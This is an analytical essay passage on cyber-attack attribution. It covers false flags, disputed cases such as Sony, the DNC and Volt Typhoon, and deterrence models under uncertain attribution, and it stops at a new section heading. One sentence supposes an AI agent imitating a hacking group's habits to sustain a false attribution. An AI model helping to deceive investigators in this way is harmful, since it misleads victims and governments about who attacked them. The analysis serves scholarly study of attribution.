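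Contractors make groups even harder to tell apart. In charges announced in March 2025, US prosecutors allege that the Chinese company i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and public security ministries. They allege that i-Soon carried out some intrusions at a bureau's request and others on its own initiative before looking for a buyer. An investigator who recognised i-Soon's habits could be confident of the company and the country without knowing which bureau, if any, had ordered the work.

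One way to tell deception from coincidence is to ask whether the misleading feature had any other use. Mimikatz steals passwords whether or not it misleads anyone. Korean or English command words would have worked just as well for Lazarus as Russian ones, and a false claim of responsibility is useful only if someone reads it. This test works poorly for Turla, because a spy can benefit from using another group's server even if nobody investigates. The test also requires some knowledge of how attackers normally work. A programmer may have planted a Russian phrase to mislead investigators, or may have copied it along with code from a Russian forum.

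### How often misdirection succeeds

The table compares the cases. The times start from different events, so they give only a rough idea of how long each deception lasted.

| Case | What the attackers faked or borrowed | What exposed it | Time to public correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhisperGate | A Polish identity | Timing and choice of victim | 3 days from the attack |
| Polish banks | Russian words | Language errors and links to known Lazarus tools | Under 3 weeks from the first press reports |
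| TV5Monde | An Islamist identity | Hosting of the group's website | 2 months from the attack |
| Neuron and Nautilus | Iranian tools and servers | More victims, and traces of Turla in Iranian systems | 23 months from the first NCSC warning |
| Storm-0156 | Pakistani tools and servers | Traffic between the two groups' servers | 2 years from Turla's first known access |

Deception through planted text and false identities lasted days or weeks, and deception through borrowed access lasted about two years. Part of the difference comes from the purpose of each operation. TV5Monde and WhisperGate were public attacks that drew many investigators at once, while Turla was spying quietly. But the pattern also fits the argument that a deception's success depends on how much of the evidence it covers.

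To survive a full investigation, a false story has to be consistent across the code, the infrastructure, the choice of targets and whatever human sources say. In a hypothetical case, if a deception had an even chance of surviving each of these four checks, and the checks were independent, it would survive all four one time in sixteen. An intruder who works through another group's real tools and servers is much more likely to pass the first two checks, which raises the chance to about one in four. If the victim hires a company that examines only the code, even a planted clue survives half the time. Deception is therefore more likely to fail against a government with several kinds of evidence than against a victim with only one.

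The choice of targets may not help investigators much either. Turla borrowed from an Iranian group in the Middle East, where the advisory says the two groups' interests overlapped. Iran therefore remained a plausible suspect. Davis and colleagues add that attackers will put the most effort into faking whichever indicator investigators trust most. An AI agent that imitated a group's habits throughout an operation might also make a consistent false story easier to maintain, although the experiment with five imitated groups did not show that it would fool an analyst.

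These cases can't show how often deception succeeds, because the table includes only deceptions that were exposed. If investigators expose nine in ten, the five known cases would suggest that at most one more remains hidden. If they expose one in ten, about 45 more would be hidden. The public record would look the same either way. Those 45 would probably differ from the known cases, since clumsy deceptions are easier to catch.

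The quick corrections are therefore poor evidence that deception usually fails. When the NCSC announced its findings about Turla, its director of operations, Paul Chichester, said of attackers who hide their identity that "our capabilities will ultimately identify them". His agency had just identified one after almost two years, but it could not have announced any that it had missed.

The number of failed attempts could also be much higher than it appears, because an analyst who sees a crude fake may dismiss it without publishing anything.

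A better estimate would need evidence that investigators can get whether or not a deception worked, such as defectors' accounts or attackers' own files. *The Insider* obtained logs from an unprotected GRU server and reported that Unit 29155's hacking team dated from 2012 and had used false flags in its disinformation campaigns. The group's recorded activity under the name Ember Bear begins only in 2021. The unit may have done little hacking before then, or its work may have gone unnoticed or been blamed on someone else.

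A deception can also be useful even if it doesn't last. France spent two months looking for Islamist hackers before the false claim at TV5Monde was largely discredited. A spy who only needs time to copy files and leave may not care what investigators conclude a year later. A state that fears retaliation has a harder task, because its deception has to last as long as the victim is willing to keep investigating.

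## Disputed attributions and how they were resolved

Investigators can suspect the wrong country even when nobody has tried to frame it. In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, so officials feared that Iraq was interfering with the deployment. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, whose homes the FBI searched on 25 February. Israeli police arrested their mentor, eighteen-year-old Ehud Tenenbaum, the following month.

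This mistake was easy to correct because the US government had not publicly accused Iraq, police could reach the suspects, and all three eventually admitted their part. When the suspect is a state, its officers seldom face trial and its government nearly always denies the charge, so even a correct attribution can stay in dispute for years. Davis and colleagues therefore treat making an attribution and persuading others to believe it as separate problems.

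### Sony Pictures and the insider theory

On 24 November 2014, employees of Sony Pictures Entertainment logged in to find a threat from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The group's malware disabled thousands of computers, and over the next month the hackers published unreleased films, financial records and executives' emails. On 8 December they told Sony to stop showing "the movie of terrorism", apparently *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un.

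The FBI blamed the North Korean government on 19 December, 25 days after the attack. In the US Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, it said it had "enough information to conclude" this, but gave no confidence level. It offered three reasons. The malware shared code, encryption and deletion methods with earlier North Korean malware. It also contained IP addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools resembled those in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources.

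Many security specialists were unconvinced. A day earlier, Rogers (2014) had argued in *Why the Sony hack is unlikely to be the work of North Korea* that the culprit was probably a disgruntled employee or ex-employee. Rogers, who ran security for the hacker conference DEF CON, pointed out that the malware contained file paths and passwords from inside Sony's network, and that the hackers had not mentioned *The Interview* until the press did. They had passed up easy ways to make money, which suggested to him that they wanted revenge. He dismissed the Korean language settings on the programmer's computer because anyone can change them. After the FBI's statement, he held to this view in The Daily Beast's *No, North Korea Didn’t Hack Sony* (2014). Lemos (2014) reported in *Security Community Debates Source of Sony Pictures Hack* that the security company Norse briefed the FBI on 29 December on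 its theory that an insider had given login details to outside hackers.

CounterPunch's *Who Was Behind the Cyberattack on Sony?* (2014) raised a different objection, that the FBI's argument was circular. The United States had blamed North Korea for the 2013 attack without publishing evidence, and was now using that attack as evidence about Sony. The criticism was fair, because all three of the FBI's reasons compared the Sony attack with something the US government had already attributed to North Korea, so an error in the earlier attributions would have carried over. Other writers, including Krebs (2014), found the resemblance to past attacks persuasive, though Krebs acknowledged that many of his readers did not.

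On 7 January 2015, FBI director James Comey disclosed that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses. Critics challenged this immediately, as Egloff (2020) recounts in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*. Later that month, *The New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years before the attack. If so, the government had better evidence than it had published, but the public still couldn't examine it.

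Prosecutors made the detailed case public in September 2018, when they unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, the North Korean programmer also charged over WannaCry. In a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018) drew on Sony's logs and on records from email and social media companies, which resolve several of the objections from 2014.

| Objection in 2014 | Evidence in the complaint | What remains open |
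|---|---|---|
| The malware contained inside knowledge of Sony's network | An employee's computer had been contacting the hackers' server since 26 September, two months before the attack | An insider could still have helped |
| The hackers adopted *The Interview* after the press did | In September they posted links to malware on the film's Facebook page and wrote a test phishing email addressed to one of its actors | Why their first message to Sony demanded money and did not mention the film |
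| The FBI relied on earlier, unproven attributions | A North Korean IP address scanned a Sony web server on 22 September; in December, someone used it to open an email account that had been used to research Sony's staff | Whether someone elsewhere had hijacked the address |

The records from North Korean addresses are the best answer to the charge that the attribution is circular, because they do not depend on what the malware resembles. A foreign hacker could have routed his traffic through North Korea, but that fits poorly with Shields's description of people at another North Korean address, who researched the defence company Lockheed Martin and also looked up North Korean television and food supplies.

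Shields links North Korea less directly to the phishing email that apparently let the hackers into Sony. The sender had registered his account with an invalid postal address. Five other accounts used the same address, and one of them had been used to register a Facebook profile that someone opened from North Korea. Shields infers that one person or group created all six accounts. He also concedes that investigators could not fully reconstruct the intrusion, because the malware had overwritten the records of where files were stored. The complaint therefore shows how the hackers could plausibly have got in without an insider, but it does not prove that no insider was involved.

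The evidence is stronger against North Korea than against Park. Shields connects accounts in Park's name to the hackers' accounts, but acknowledges that other people may have used Park's accounts too. He also had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Park has never been tried, and the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* says that he is presumed innocent.

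Independent companies confirmed part of the case. In 2016 a group led by the security company Novetta linked the Sony malware to Lazarus, according to Davis and colleagues. This link supported the FBI's claim that the same hackers had carried out several attacks, but not its claim that they worked for North Korea. Mandiant's support was less independent because the company had investigated the breach for Sony and later advised the prosecutors.

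By the time of the complaint, few specialists still defended the insider theory, but some people outside the field did. Seth Rogen, who co-directed *The Interview*, said in 2018 that he still did not believe North Korea was responsible. Egloff argues that publishing some evidence in 2014 and 2015 had weakened the government's case, since critics could find an innocent explanation for each clue. The argument is convincing for the FBI's brief statements, but less so for the complaint, where an alternative explanation has to account for dozens of connected accounts. Egloff relied on commentators' reactions rather than opinion surveys, so it is unclear how many people the statements or the complaint persuaded.

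The US government imposed new sanctions on North Korea on 2 January 2015, two weeks after the FBI's statement, while some people still doubted the attribution.

### The Democratic National Committee

In the next big dispute, the hackers themselves contested the attribution. On 14 June 2016 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, and the security company CrowdStrike announced that two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29, had broken into the DNC's network. Several other security companies soon agreed. On 15 June someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be the sole hacker and posted stolen documents as proof. He later said he was Romanian, but struggled to answer a journalist's questions in Romanian.

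The US government waited until 7 October, 115 days after CrowdStrike's announcement, to say it was confident that the Russian government had directed the intrusion. Egloff attributes much of the delay to officials' fear of appearing to interfere in the presidential election. In August, Comey drafted a newspaper article blaming Russia but never published it. With no official account yet published, the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, could suggest in a televised debate that the culprit might be China or someone who weighed 400 pounds. In January 2017, the intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that the GRU had used Guccifer 2.0 to release the documents.

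In July 2017 a group of former US intelligence officers, Veteran Intelligence Professionals for Sanity, argued that the DNC had not been hacked. File timestamps suggested that someone had copied 1,976 megabytes of DNC data in 87 seconds on 5 July 2016, or 22.7 megabytes per second. The group considered this too fast for a theft over the internet and concluded that someone inside the DNC had copied the files to a storage device. *The Nation* magazine brought the argument to a wider audience that August.

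The calculation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A speed of 22.7 megabytes per second is about 182 megabits per second, which commercial data centres could easily reach in 2016. A timestamp may also record only the last time someone copied a file, so a thief could have stolen the files slowly over the internet and later copied them quickly between his own machines. The files came from an archive that Guccifer 2.0 released in September, so their timestamps are not evidence of how anyone took the emails that WikiLeaks published in July. Several members of the veterans' group publicly disagreed with its conclusion.

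Critics also asked why the FBI had never taken the DNC's servers. The bureau relied on CrowdStrike's copies, though Comey said he would have preferred direct access. Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, reported in 2019 that the FBI had received traffic logs and images (complete copies) of DNC servers. Investigators normally work from images, so the physical machines would probably have added little. The critics' concern was still reasonable, because the victim was paying the company that collected the evidence. Shawn Henry of CrowdStrike told Congress that his company had found signs that the intruders took data from the network, but had not directly observed them taking it.

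When US prosecutors charged twelve GRU officers on 13 July 2018, they also relied on evidence from outside the DNC. They alleged that the officers had moved compressed DNC files to a computer they rented in Illinois. They also alleged that on the afternoon of 15 June 2016, someone used a Moscow server managed by a GRU unit to search for English phrases including "worldwide known" and "think twice about". About two hours later, Guccifer 2.0 published his first post, which contained those phrases. CrowdStrike could not have created evidence of the Moscow searches by altering an image of a DNC server. But the prosecutors did not explain how they knew about the searches, and no court has tested the claim because none of the officers has stood trial.

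The bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee also concluded that Russia was responsible. But three days after the charges, President Trump stood beside Vladimir Putin in Helsinki, asked where the server was, and said he saw no reason why it would have been Russia. The next day he said he had meant "wouldn't". Trump had access to the agencies' secret evidence, so publishing more of it would not necessarily have settled the dispute.

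### Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments disclosed that Volt Typhoon, a group they described as sponsored by the Chinese state, had broken into US critical infrastructure. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had stayed in some networks for at least five years. They stated its connection to China as a fact, and assessed with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis.

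China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied with three reports between April and October 2024. It called Volt Typhoon a "conspiratorial swindling campaign" by US intelligence agencies, and said the agencies wanted bigger budgets and the renewal of a law that lets them collect foreigners' communications. It argued that some of the published indicators of compromise pointed to Dark Power, a ransomware gang. It also noted that US agencies have tools for planting false clues. One is the CIA's Marble Framework, which WikiLeaks published in 2017. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues write in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* that it has been described as able to change the language in source code from English to Russian or Farsi.

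These arguments do little to clear China. Security companies first described Dark Power in early 2023, but Microsoft traced Volt Typhoon to mid-2021. A ransomware gang has little reason to stay in a water company's network for years without demanding money. The Marble Framework shows that the CIA could plant foreign words in malware, but Volt Typhoon mostly used programs already on its victims' machines, so there was little code to plant them in.

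The Chinese centre had a stronger case when it complained about the lack of proof. The allied agencies wrote their advisories to help companies find the intruders, and published much less about how they had linked the intruders to the Chinese government. Private companies have since described the group's methods and its network of hijacked routers in more detail. Most of these companies are American, so they are unlikely to persuade Beijing.

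The closest thing to a confession is a leaked account of a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025. A Chinese official at the meeting had apparently linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan, and American officials took this as an indirect admission and a warning. The account comes from the American side, and the official reportedly never said outright that China was responsible. China still publicly denies responsibility.

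### The National Time Service Center

China made its own detailed accusation on 19 October 2025, when its Ministry of State Security blamed the NSA for attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre keeps the country's standard time, which communications, finance and power networks depend on. The ministry said the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand of mobile phone to steal data from the centre's staff, used stolen logins to enter the centre's computers from April 2023, and deployed 42 specialised hacking tools between August 2023 and June 2024. The ministry claimed to have "ironclad evidence".

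China's national computer emergency team published a technical account the same day. It named several of the alleged tools and compared one of them with DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2017. Outsiders have copies of DanderSpritz, but to test the comparison they would also need the malware from Xi'an rather than a written description of it. No laboratory outside China is known to have confirmed the match from the original files.

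Even an exact match would leave some doubt, because any capable programmer has been able to adapt DanderSpritz since it leaked. The ministry would need evidence of a kind that outsiders could not have copied, such as records of who controlled the servers.

The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the operation. The US embassy in Beijing did not address the details and instead accused China of hacking American networks. Neither response is evidence of innocence. The accusation is unverified but plausible, because a timing centre would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

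China had made a similar complaint in 2015, after US officials blamed it for the OPM theft. It called the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific" and demanded an end to "groundless accusations". By that standard, China's own case over the time centre also needs evidence that others can examine.

### What can settle a dispute

No international rule specifies how much evidence an accuser must publish. Grindal and colleagues point out that no forensic process is internationally recognised, so people often judge an attribution by the reputation of whoever makes it. Davis and colleagues list what makes an accuser credible: strong evidence, relevant skills, a record of being right, a reputation for impartiality, and a transparent method that others can review. A government can build a record over time, but secrecy makes it hard to be transparent about its method.

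US charges give names, dates and specific claims that can be checked against other evidence, but they are still one side's account. Grindal and colleagues note that a grand jury, which approves most serious US federal charges, meets in secret and does not hear from the accused. The complaint over the Sony attack became public 45 months after the attack, and prosecutors charged the GRU officers 25 months after CrowdStrike's announcement.

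Independent confirmation can arrive much sooner, but may be rare. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 suspected state operations from 2016 to early 2018. Seventy had been publicly attributed, but only seven had attributions from both governments and private bodies. Not all seven were independently confirmed, because the count includes news reports that quoted unnamed officials. But several companies may have separately investigated some of the 48 incidents that only private bodies attributed.

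Governments have also tried to gain credibility by making joint accusations. After NotPetya, Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that an assessment becomes more certain as more states take part in attribution. That is true if each state examines the evidence for itself. But Egloff notes that New Zealand joined the condemnation without making its own assessment, and that Canada blamed only "actors in Russia". If several governments rely on one country's intelligence, their statements show trust in that country but add no evidence. Joint accusations can still make it easier for governments to impose sanctions together.

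Davis and colleagues propose an independent organisation, with no governments as members, that would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence. Microsoft, which might benefit from such a body, paid for the study. Egloff would give a similar role to universities in several countries, so they could check each other for national bias. Investigators under either proposal could have tested the file-copying argument about the DNC within days, or compared the Xi'an malware with DanderSpritz if China had handed it over. They would not have had the NSA's access to North Korean networks, though, and Davis and colleagues accept that their organisation could not resolve cases that depend on secret intelligence.

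## Deterrence theory when the attacker's identity is uncertain

A state planning an intrusion doesn't need to worry much about whether outside experts will accept an attribution. It has to worry about whether the victim will reach one and act on it. In the simplest theory, the threat of punishment deters the state if

P(detection) × P(attribution, given detection) × P(punishment, given attribution) × cost > value

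### The deterrence condition

Detection means that the victim notices the intrusion. Attribution here means that the victim's government identifies the right state and is confident enough to act, whether or not it says so publicly. The third probability is the chance that it then punishes that state, openly or secretly. The cost is the harm the punishment does. The punishment need not be another cyberattack, as *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* points out. The value is what the attacker gains from the operation, minus what it spends on it.

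All five terms are the attacker's own estimates. Lin's point that no attacker can be sure of staying hidden means only that the chance of punishment is above zero, and it may still be too small to matter. The attacker also has trouble judging the cost. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) note that cyber weapons rely largely on flaws nobody else knows about, so a government that demonstrates one as a warning makes it useless.

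In an invented example, an attacker would gain 100 from an intrusion and lose 300 if punished. He estimates a 70 per cent chance of detection, a 60 per cent chance of attribution after detection, and a 50 per cent chance of punishment after attribution. The chance of all three is 21 per cent, so his expected loss is 63 and he goes ahead. Certain detection alone would raise the expected loss to 90, which is still too little to deter him. Certain attribution alone would raise it to 105, just enough to deter him, and certain punishment alone would raise it to 126. A reputation for always retaliating would therefore help this victim more than perfect attribution.

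Delay can undo deterrence. Suppose punishment is certain once the victim has attributed the intrusion, so the expected cost is 126, but the attacker discounts punishment by a sixth for each year of delay. If punishment comes after a year, the expected cost is 105 and he still holds back. If it comes after 30 months, the time US prosecutors took to bring charges over the Equifax breach, the expected cost is about 80 and he attacks. He is deterred only if punishment comes within about 15 months. A leader who expects to leave office within a year might ignore any later punishment.

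A long stay in the network also increases the intruder's gain. If he gains 10 for every month he can read a ministry's email, he has gained 130 after 13 months, roughly the average stay in the BRICKSTORM cases. That exceeds the undiscounted expected penalty of 126. An intruder who needs only one file may have most of the value as soon as he copies it, and no later punishment can take it back. Delay can also lower the probabilities of attribution and punishment, because logs expire and governments turn to other problems.

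Some of the delay comes from what punishment requires. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* that retaliation must be timely to deter, but the victim must judge how culpable a state is as well as who broke in. The extra time and evidence this takes discourage states from relying on punishment.

### Valuable targets and able attackers

Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), finds that deterrence is effective for high-value targets, while defence is a wiser investment for lower-value ones, according to a summary in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017).

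There are two reasons to expect attribution to be easier when the target is valuable. First, reaching such a target takes a more complex operation, with more steps that can each leave a trace. If every step had an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing the attacker, a 10-step operation would reveal the attacker 18 per cent of the time and a 100-step operation 87 per cent of the time. Second, victims investigate serious losses more thoroughly. A government that would ignore the theft of a mailing list may have its intelligence agencies investigate the theft of a weapon design for years.

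But the value to the attacker also rises. If one target is worth ten times as much as another, the expected punishment has to be ten times as heavy to deter the theft. Tripling the chance of punishment from 10 to 30 per cent is enough only if the punishment is also more than three times as severe.

The most capable attackers also choose the most valuable targets. Stuxnet is hard to reconcile with the optimistic view, because the operation was very complex and its target, an Iranian enrichment plant, was extremely valuable. For more than a year, Iran blamed the broken centrifuges on bad parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage, and European researchers eventually found the malware. The operation almost escaped detection, which is the first part of the condition.

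Attackers can run a greater risk of being identified at valuable targets even when victims there identify a smaller share of intruders. This can happen if valuable targets draw more able attackers. Suppose victims identify 10 per cent of able attackers and 40 per cent of clumsy ones at ordinary targets, and twice those shares at valuable targets. If nine in ten intruders at ordinary targets are clumsy and nine in ten at valuable targets are able, victims identify 37 per cent of all intruders at ordinary targets and 26 per cent at valuable ones. In this example, the extra risk at valuable targets might deter a clumsy state but not an able one.

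### Several suspects and an uncertain signal

The simple condition includes only an attacker and a victim. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) adds other suspects, so the victim may retaliate against the wrong one.

"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several states, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack at a time. That state knows what it would gain and decides whether to attack. The defender then sees a signal representing all the available evidence, such as the systems targeted, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal can produce a false alarm when nobody has attacked, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong state. The defender combines the signal with what it knows about how often each state attacks, and retaliates against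 a state if that state is likely enough to be guilty. The threshold for retaliation depends on how much the defender gains from punishing the right state compared with what it loses by punishing the wrong one.

A state deciding whether to attack compares its gain with the extra risk of retaliation that attacking creates. If it faces a 30 per cent chance of retaliation when it attacks and a 10 per cent chance when it doesn't, only the 20-point difference deters it. A state that may be wrongly blamed and punished even if it doesn't attack has less to lose by attacking.

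The model's main result is that one state's aggression encourages the others. Suppose the defender retaliates only if she is at least 60 per cent sure who attacked, and she finds evidence that is twice as likely if State B attacked than if State A did. If the two states attack equally often, the probability that B is guilty is 67 per cent, and she retaliates. If A begins to attack twice as often, the same evidence implies only a 50 per cent probability that B is guilty, and she does not retaliate. B can then attack with less risk of retaliation, and its additional attacks reduce the suspicion on A.

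This escalation has a limit because suspicion depends on how often states attack relative to one another. If A and B both double their attacks, each is at least as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which no state or defender would gain by changing its own.

One criticism of the 2018 US cyber strategy is that it concentrates on China and Russia. A third state could attack while suspicion falls on those two, and its attacks would then make theirs harder to attribute. *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), a plain-language version of the argument, concludes that a government that becomes worse at deterring one adversary becomes worse at deterring all of them.

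The evidence for this effect is thin. Baliga and colleagues cite the North Korean disguise in the Olympic attack and Turla's use of Iranian tools. Those cases show Russian hackers hiding behind states that were already under suspicion, but not that Russia attacked more often because it could hide. The model also predicts that attackers will tend to imitate aggressive states and, less obviously, states whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a defender has good reason to trust evidence that points to the latter.

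### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better attribution does not always reduce attacks in this model. The effect depends on which mistakes it removes.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She detects more attacks and always identifies the new ones correctly | Same or fewer | The guilty state faces more retaliation and the other states gain no cover |
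| She misses attacks that she used to detect but could not attribute confidently enough to punish | Same or fewer | Those attacks no longer blur the evidence against other states |
| She has fewer false alarms | Same or fewer | Each warning is more credible |
| She detects more attacks and identifies them as well as before | Same or fewer | Real attacks make up more of the warnings |
| She detects more attacks that are especially hard to identify | Can increase | The new cases blur the evidence against everyone |
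| She refines evidence that was already strong enough to trigger retaliation | Can increase | Weaker evidence becomes less convincing |

The second row seems odd, but Baliga and colleagues explain it with Solar Sunrise, in which US officials mistook an intrusion by teenagers for an Iraqi one. If that mistake made the United States unwilling to respond to genuine Iraqi attacks, the United States would have deterred Iraq better by never noticing the teenagers. The model counts only the effect of detection on deterrence, though a real victim also detects intrusions in order to remove the intruder and fix the flaw.

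The fifth row gives a numerical example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly attributes the rest to Israel. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Evidence pointing to Israel is therefore correct 76 per cent of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always correct.

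Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating on that evidence, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those attacks appear to come from Israel, which makes the evidence against Israel unreliable too. In the new equilibrium, both states attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates, even though it detects more attacks than before.

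A simpler example, with a single suspect, shows how evidence can become too precise. The suspect's gain from attacking is a third of his loss from retaliation, and the defender retaliates only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A warning appears in three quarters of attacks, and a false warning appears in a quarter of periods without an attack. In equilibrium, the suspect attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two thirds of the warnings.

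The defender now discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of his attacks. A warning without the snippet becomes weaker evidence against him, because a real attack might have contained it. At the old rate of attack, the probability that he was guilty after such a warning would be only 40 per cent instead of 50, so she would not retaliate. Retaliating only when she finds the snippet would not deter him either, because he would face a 25 per cent risk of the penalty for a gain worth 33 per cent of it. He therefore raises his rate of attack from a quarter to a third, at which point a warning without the snippet is again enough to justify retaliation.

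This result assumes that the attacker knows the defender's evidence has changed, and that the defender can't commit in advance to retaliating when she would later prefer not to. Intelligence agencies hide their best sources, though, and an improvement that the attacker doesn't know about can only help the defender. Baliga and colleagues consider it unrealistic that attackers would know nothing, and expect the same effects if attackers know roughly what the defender can see. That seems fair for methods that security companies publish, but less so for a secret camera outside a hacking group's workroom.

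If the defender can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, every state attacks as often as before or less often. The best policy still does not increase retaliation after every warning. In one example, commitment raises the rate of retaliation after the strongest evidence from one half to three quarters, and lowers it after weaker evidence from one half to zero. Once the threat has reduced real attacks, a larger share of weak warnings are false alarms. Baliga and colleagues also advise aiming threats at the states most likely to respond to them, which are not necessarily the most aggressive.

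In the model, giving the defender a more destructive means of retaliation always improves deterrence, but giving her a milder one can weaken it. If she is unsure of the culprit, she may choose the mild option where she would otherwise have used the harsh one, and attackers anticipate this. The result for more destructive retaliation assumes that the punished state never strikes back. Fear of escalation is one of the main reasons real governments hesitate, so it would be risky to conclude from this model that they should threaten more.

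### Attacks that a victim can attribute and still tolerates

In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender who is certain of the culprit always wants to retaliate. Edwards and colleagues drop that assumption in their "blame game". In this game, an attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame him. Blaming can include a counterattack as well as an accusation.

The attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. He may be invulnerable because the victim has no suitable way to respond, or because his attack is too sophisticated for anyone to trace conclusively. The victim is "knowledgeable" if she can tell whether blaming him will hurt him. Blaming a vulnerable attacker harms him and benefits her. Blaming an invulnerable one only harms her, for example by making her look weak. Staying silent also harms her, for example by provoking public anger at her inaction.

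A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, so he attacks only if his gain exceeds the harm from blame. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, and the knowledgeable victim blames him only if silence would harm her more than a futile accusation. If she would lose 2 by staying silent and 5 by accusing him, she says nothing even though she knows who did it. If public anger raises her loss from silence to 7, she accuses him, but this does not deter him. The damage from the attack does not affect her choice, because she suffers it either way.

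A victim who does not know whether the attacker is vulnerable should blame him if she estimates the probability that he is vulnerable to be greater than (C − n)/(g + C), where C is her loss from blaming an invulnerable attacker, n is her loss from staying silent and g is her gain from blaming a vulnerable one. With C = 8, n = 2 and g = 4, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls if the loss from silence or the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker increases.

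Edwards and colleagues illustrate the game with Syria, which did not immediately acknowledge Israel's bombing of a nuclear facility under construction, let alone blame Israel. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to retaliate. They say growing public pressure led the US to accuse Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee, and note that President Obama doubted public shaming would affect Moscow. RUSI, a London defence institute, reports a similar reluctance in Britain, where officials are often confident they know who is responsible but delay, soften or drop public attribution. One of its examples concerns criminals, so the pattern is not limited to attacks by states.

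The game fits these cases only because nobody measured beforehand how much harm a government would suffer from accusing someone or from staying silent. Whichever the government chose, a reader can infer that the other option would have been worse for it.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving her own attribution. That follows if the attacker is invulnerable to blame, but their results are less discouraging if he is vulnerable. When the victim is not confident enough to blame him, a vulnerable attacker attacks unless he thinks she is sufficiently likely to be knowledgeable. If he would gain 30 from the attack and lose 100 if blamed, he will hold back if he thinks the chance that she is knowledgeable is above 30 per cent. This is the simple deterrence condition with one probability instead of three. Better attribution could therefore prevent the attack,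 provided he learns of it.

The game also leaves out much of the attribution problem. It has only one possible attacker, so the victim cannot blame the wrong state. It does not distinguish between a victim who cannot identify the attacker and one who can but does not know whether blame would hurt the attacker. A government that cannot identify the attacker needs investigators, while one that is unsure whether blame would hurt needs advice on the attacker's economy and politics.

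### Quantities nobody has measured

None of the three probabilities in the deterrence condition has a reliable estimate for state intrusions, and the condition is very sensitive to them. If each could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, the chance of punishment would lie between about 3 and 73 per cent. With a penalty of 300, the expected penalty would then be between about 8 and 219, so a theft worth 100 to the attacker could be clearly worthwhile or clearly not.

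Governments could narrow the range by hiring testers to break into protected networks and counting how many intrusions the owners notice, although the testers might be less able than the best state hackers. They could also test analysts on intrusions whose perpetrators the government already knows. Governments, unlike outsiders, also know how often they have punished a state in private.

The models also depend on quantities that are harder to observe. The model by Baliga and colleagues requires knowing how the signals from each state's attacks overlap and how willing the defender is to risk punishing an innocent state. Edwards and colleagues admit that reasonable values for any of their parameters are hard to find, and hope that policymakers will estimate them before the next attack. A government can at least consider what it would lose by staying silent or making a failed accusation. It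 is much harder to estimate what the attacker gains, how much it fears blame and what it thinks of the victim's investigators without access to the attacker's deliberations.

Neither model includes the time an investigation takes. The defender responds as soon as she sees the evidence, so the models cannot show whether a six-month delay in attribution would weaken deterrence slightly or eliminate it. That depends on how fast the attacker profits and how heavily he discounts later penalties, and nobody has measured either. How states behave after an accusation is only indirect evidence, because it reflects both the effect of being identified and the effect of any punishment that follows.

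## What states do after they are named

In February 2013, Mandiant linked the hacking group APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army. In May, *The New York Times* reported that the group had gone quiet after the exposure and removed its tools from victims' networks. Within three months it was back, often attacking the same victims from new servers, and Mandiant estimated that it was working at 60 to 70 per cent of its earlier level. In its next annual report, Mandiant said the group had taken about five months to return to consistent activity. Another Chinese group, which the *Times* had exposed in January, took about as long.

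Exposure interrupted APT1's work but did not end it. When intrusions become rarer after an accusation, the state may have stopped, paused, moved to other targets or learned to hide better. Victims cannot at first tell which has happened. A pause becomes clear only when the group returns, and better hiding only when someone finds an intrusion that began during the apparent lull.

### The fall in Chinese intrusions

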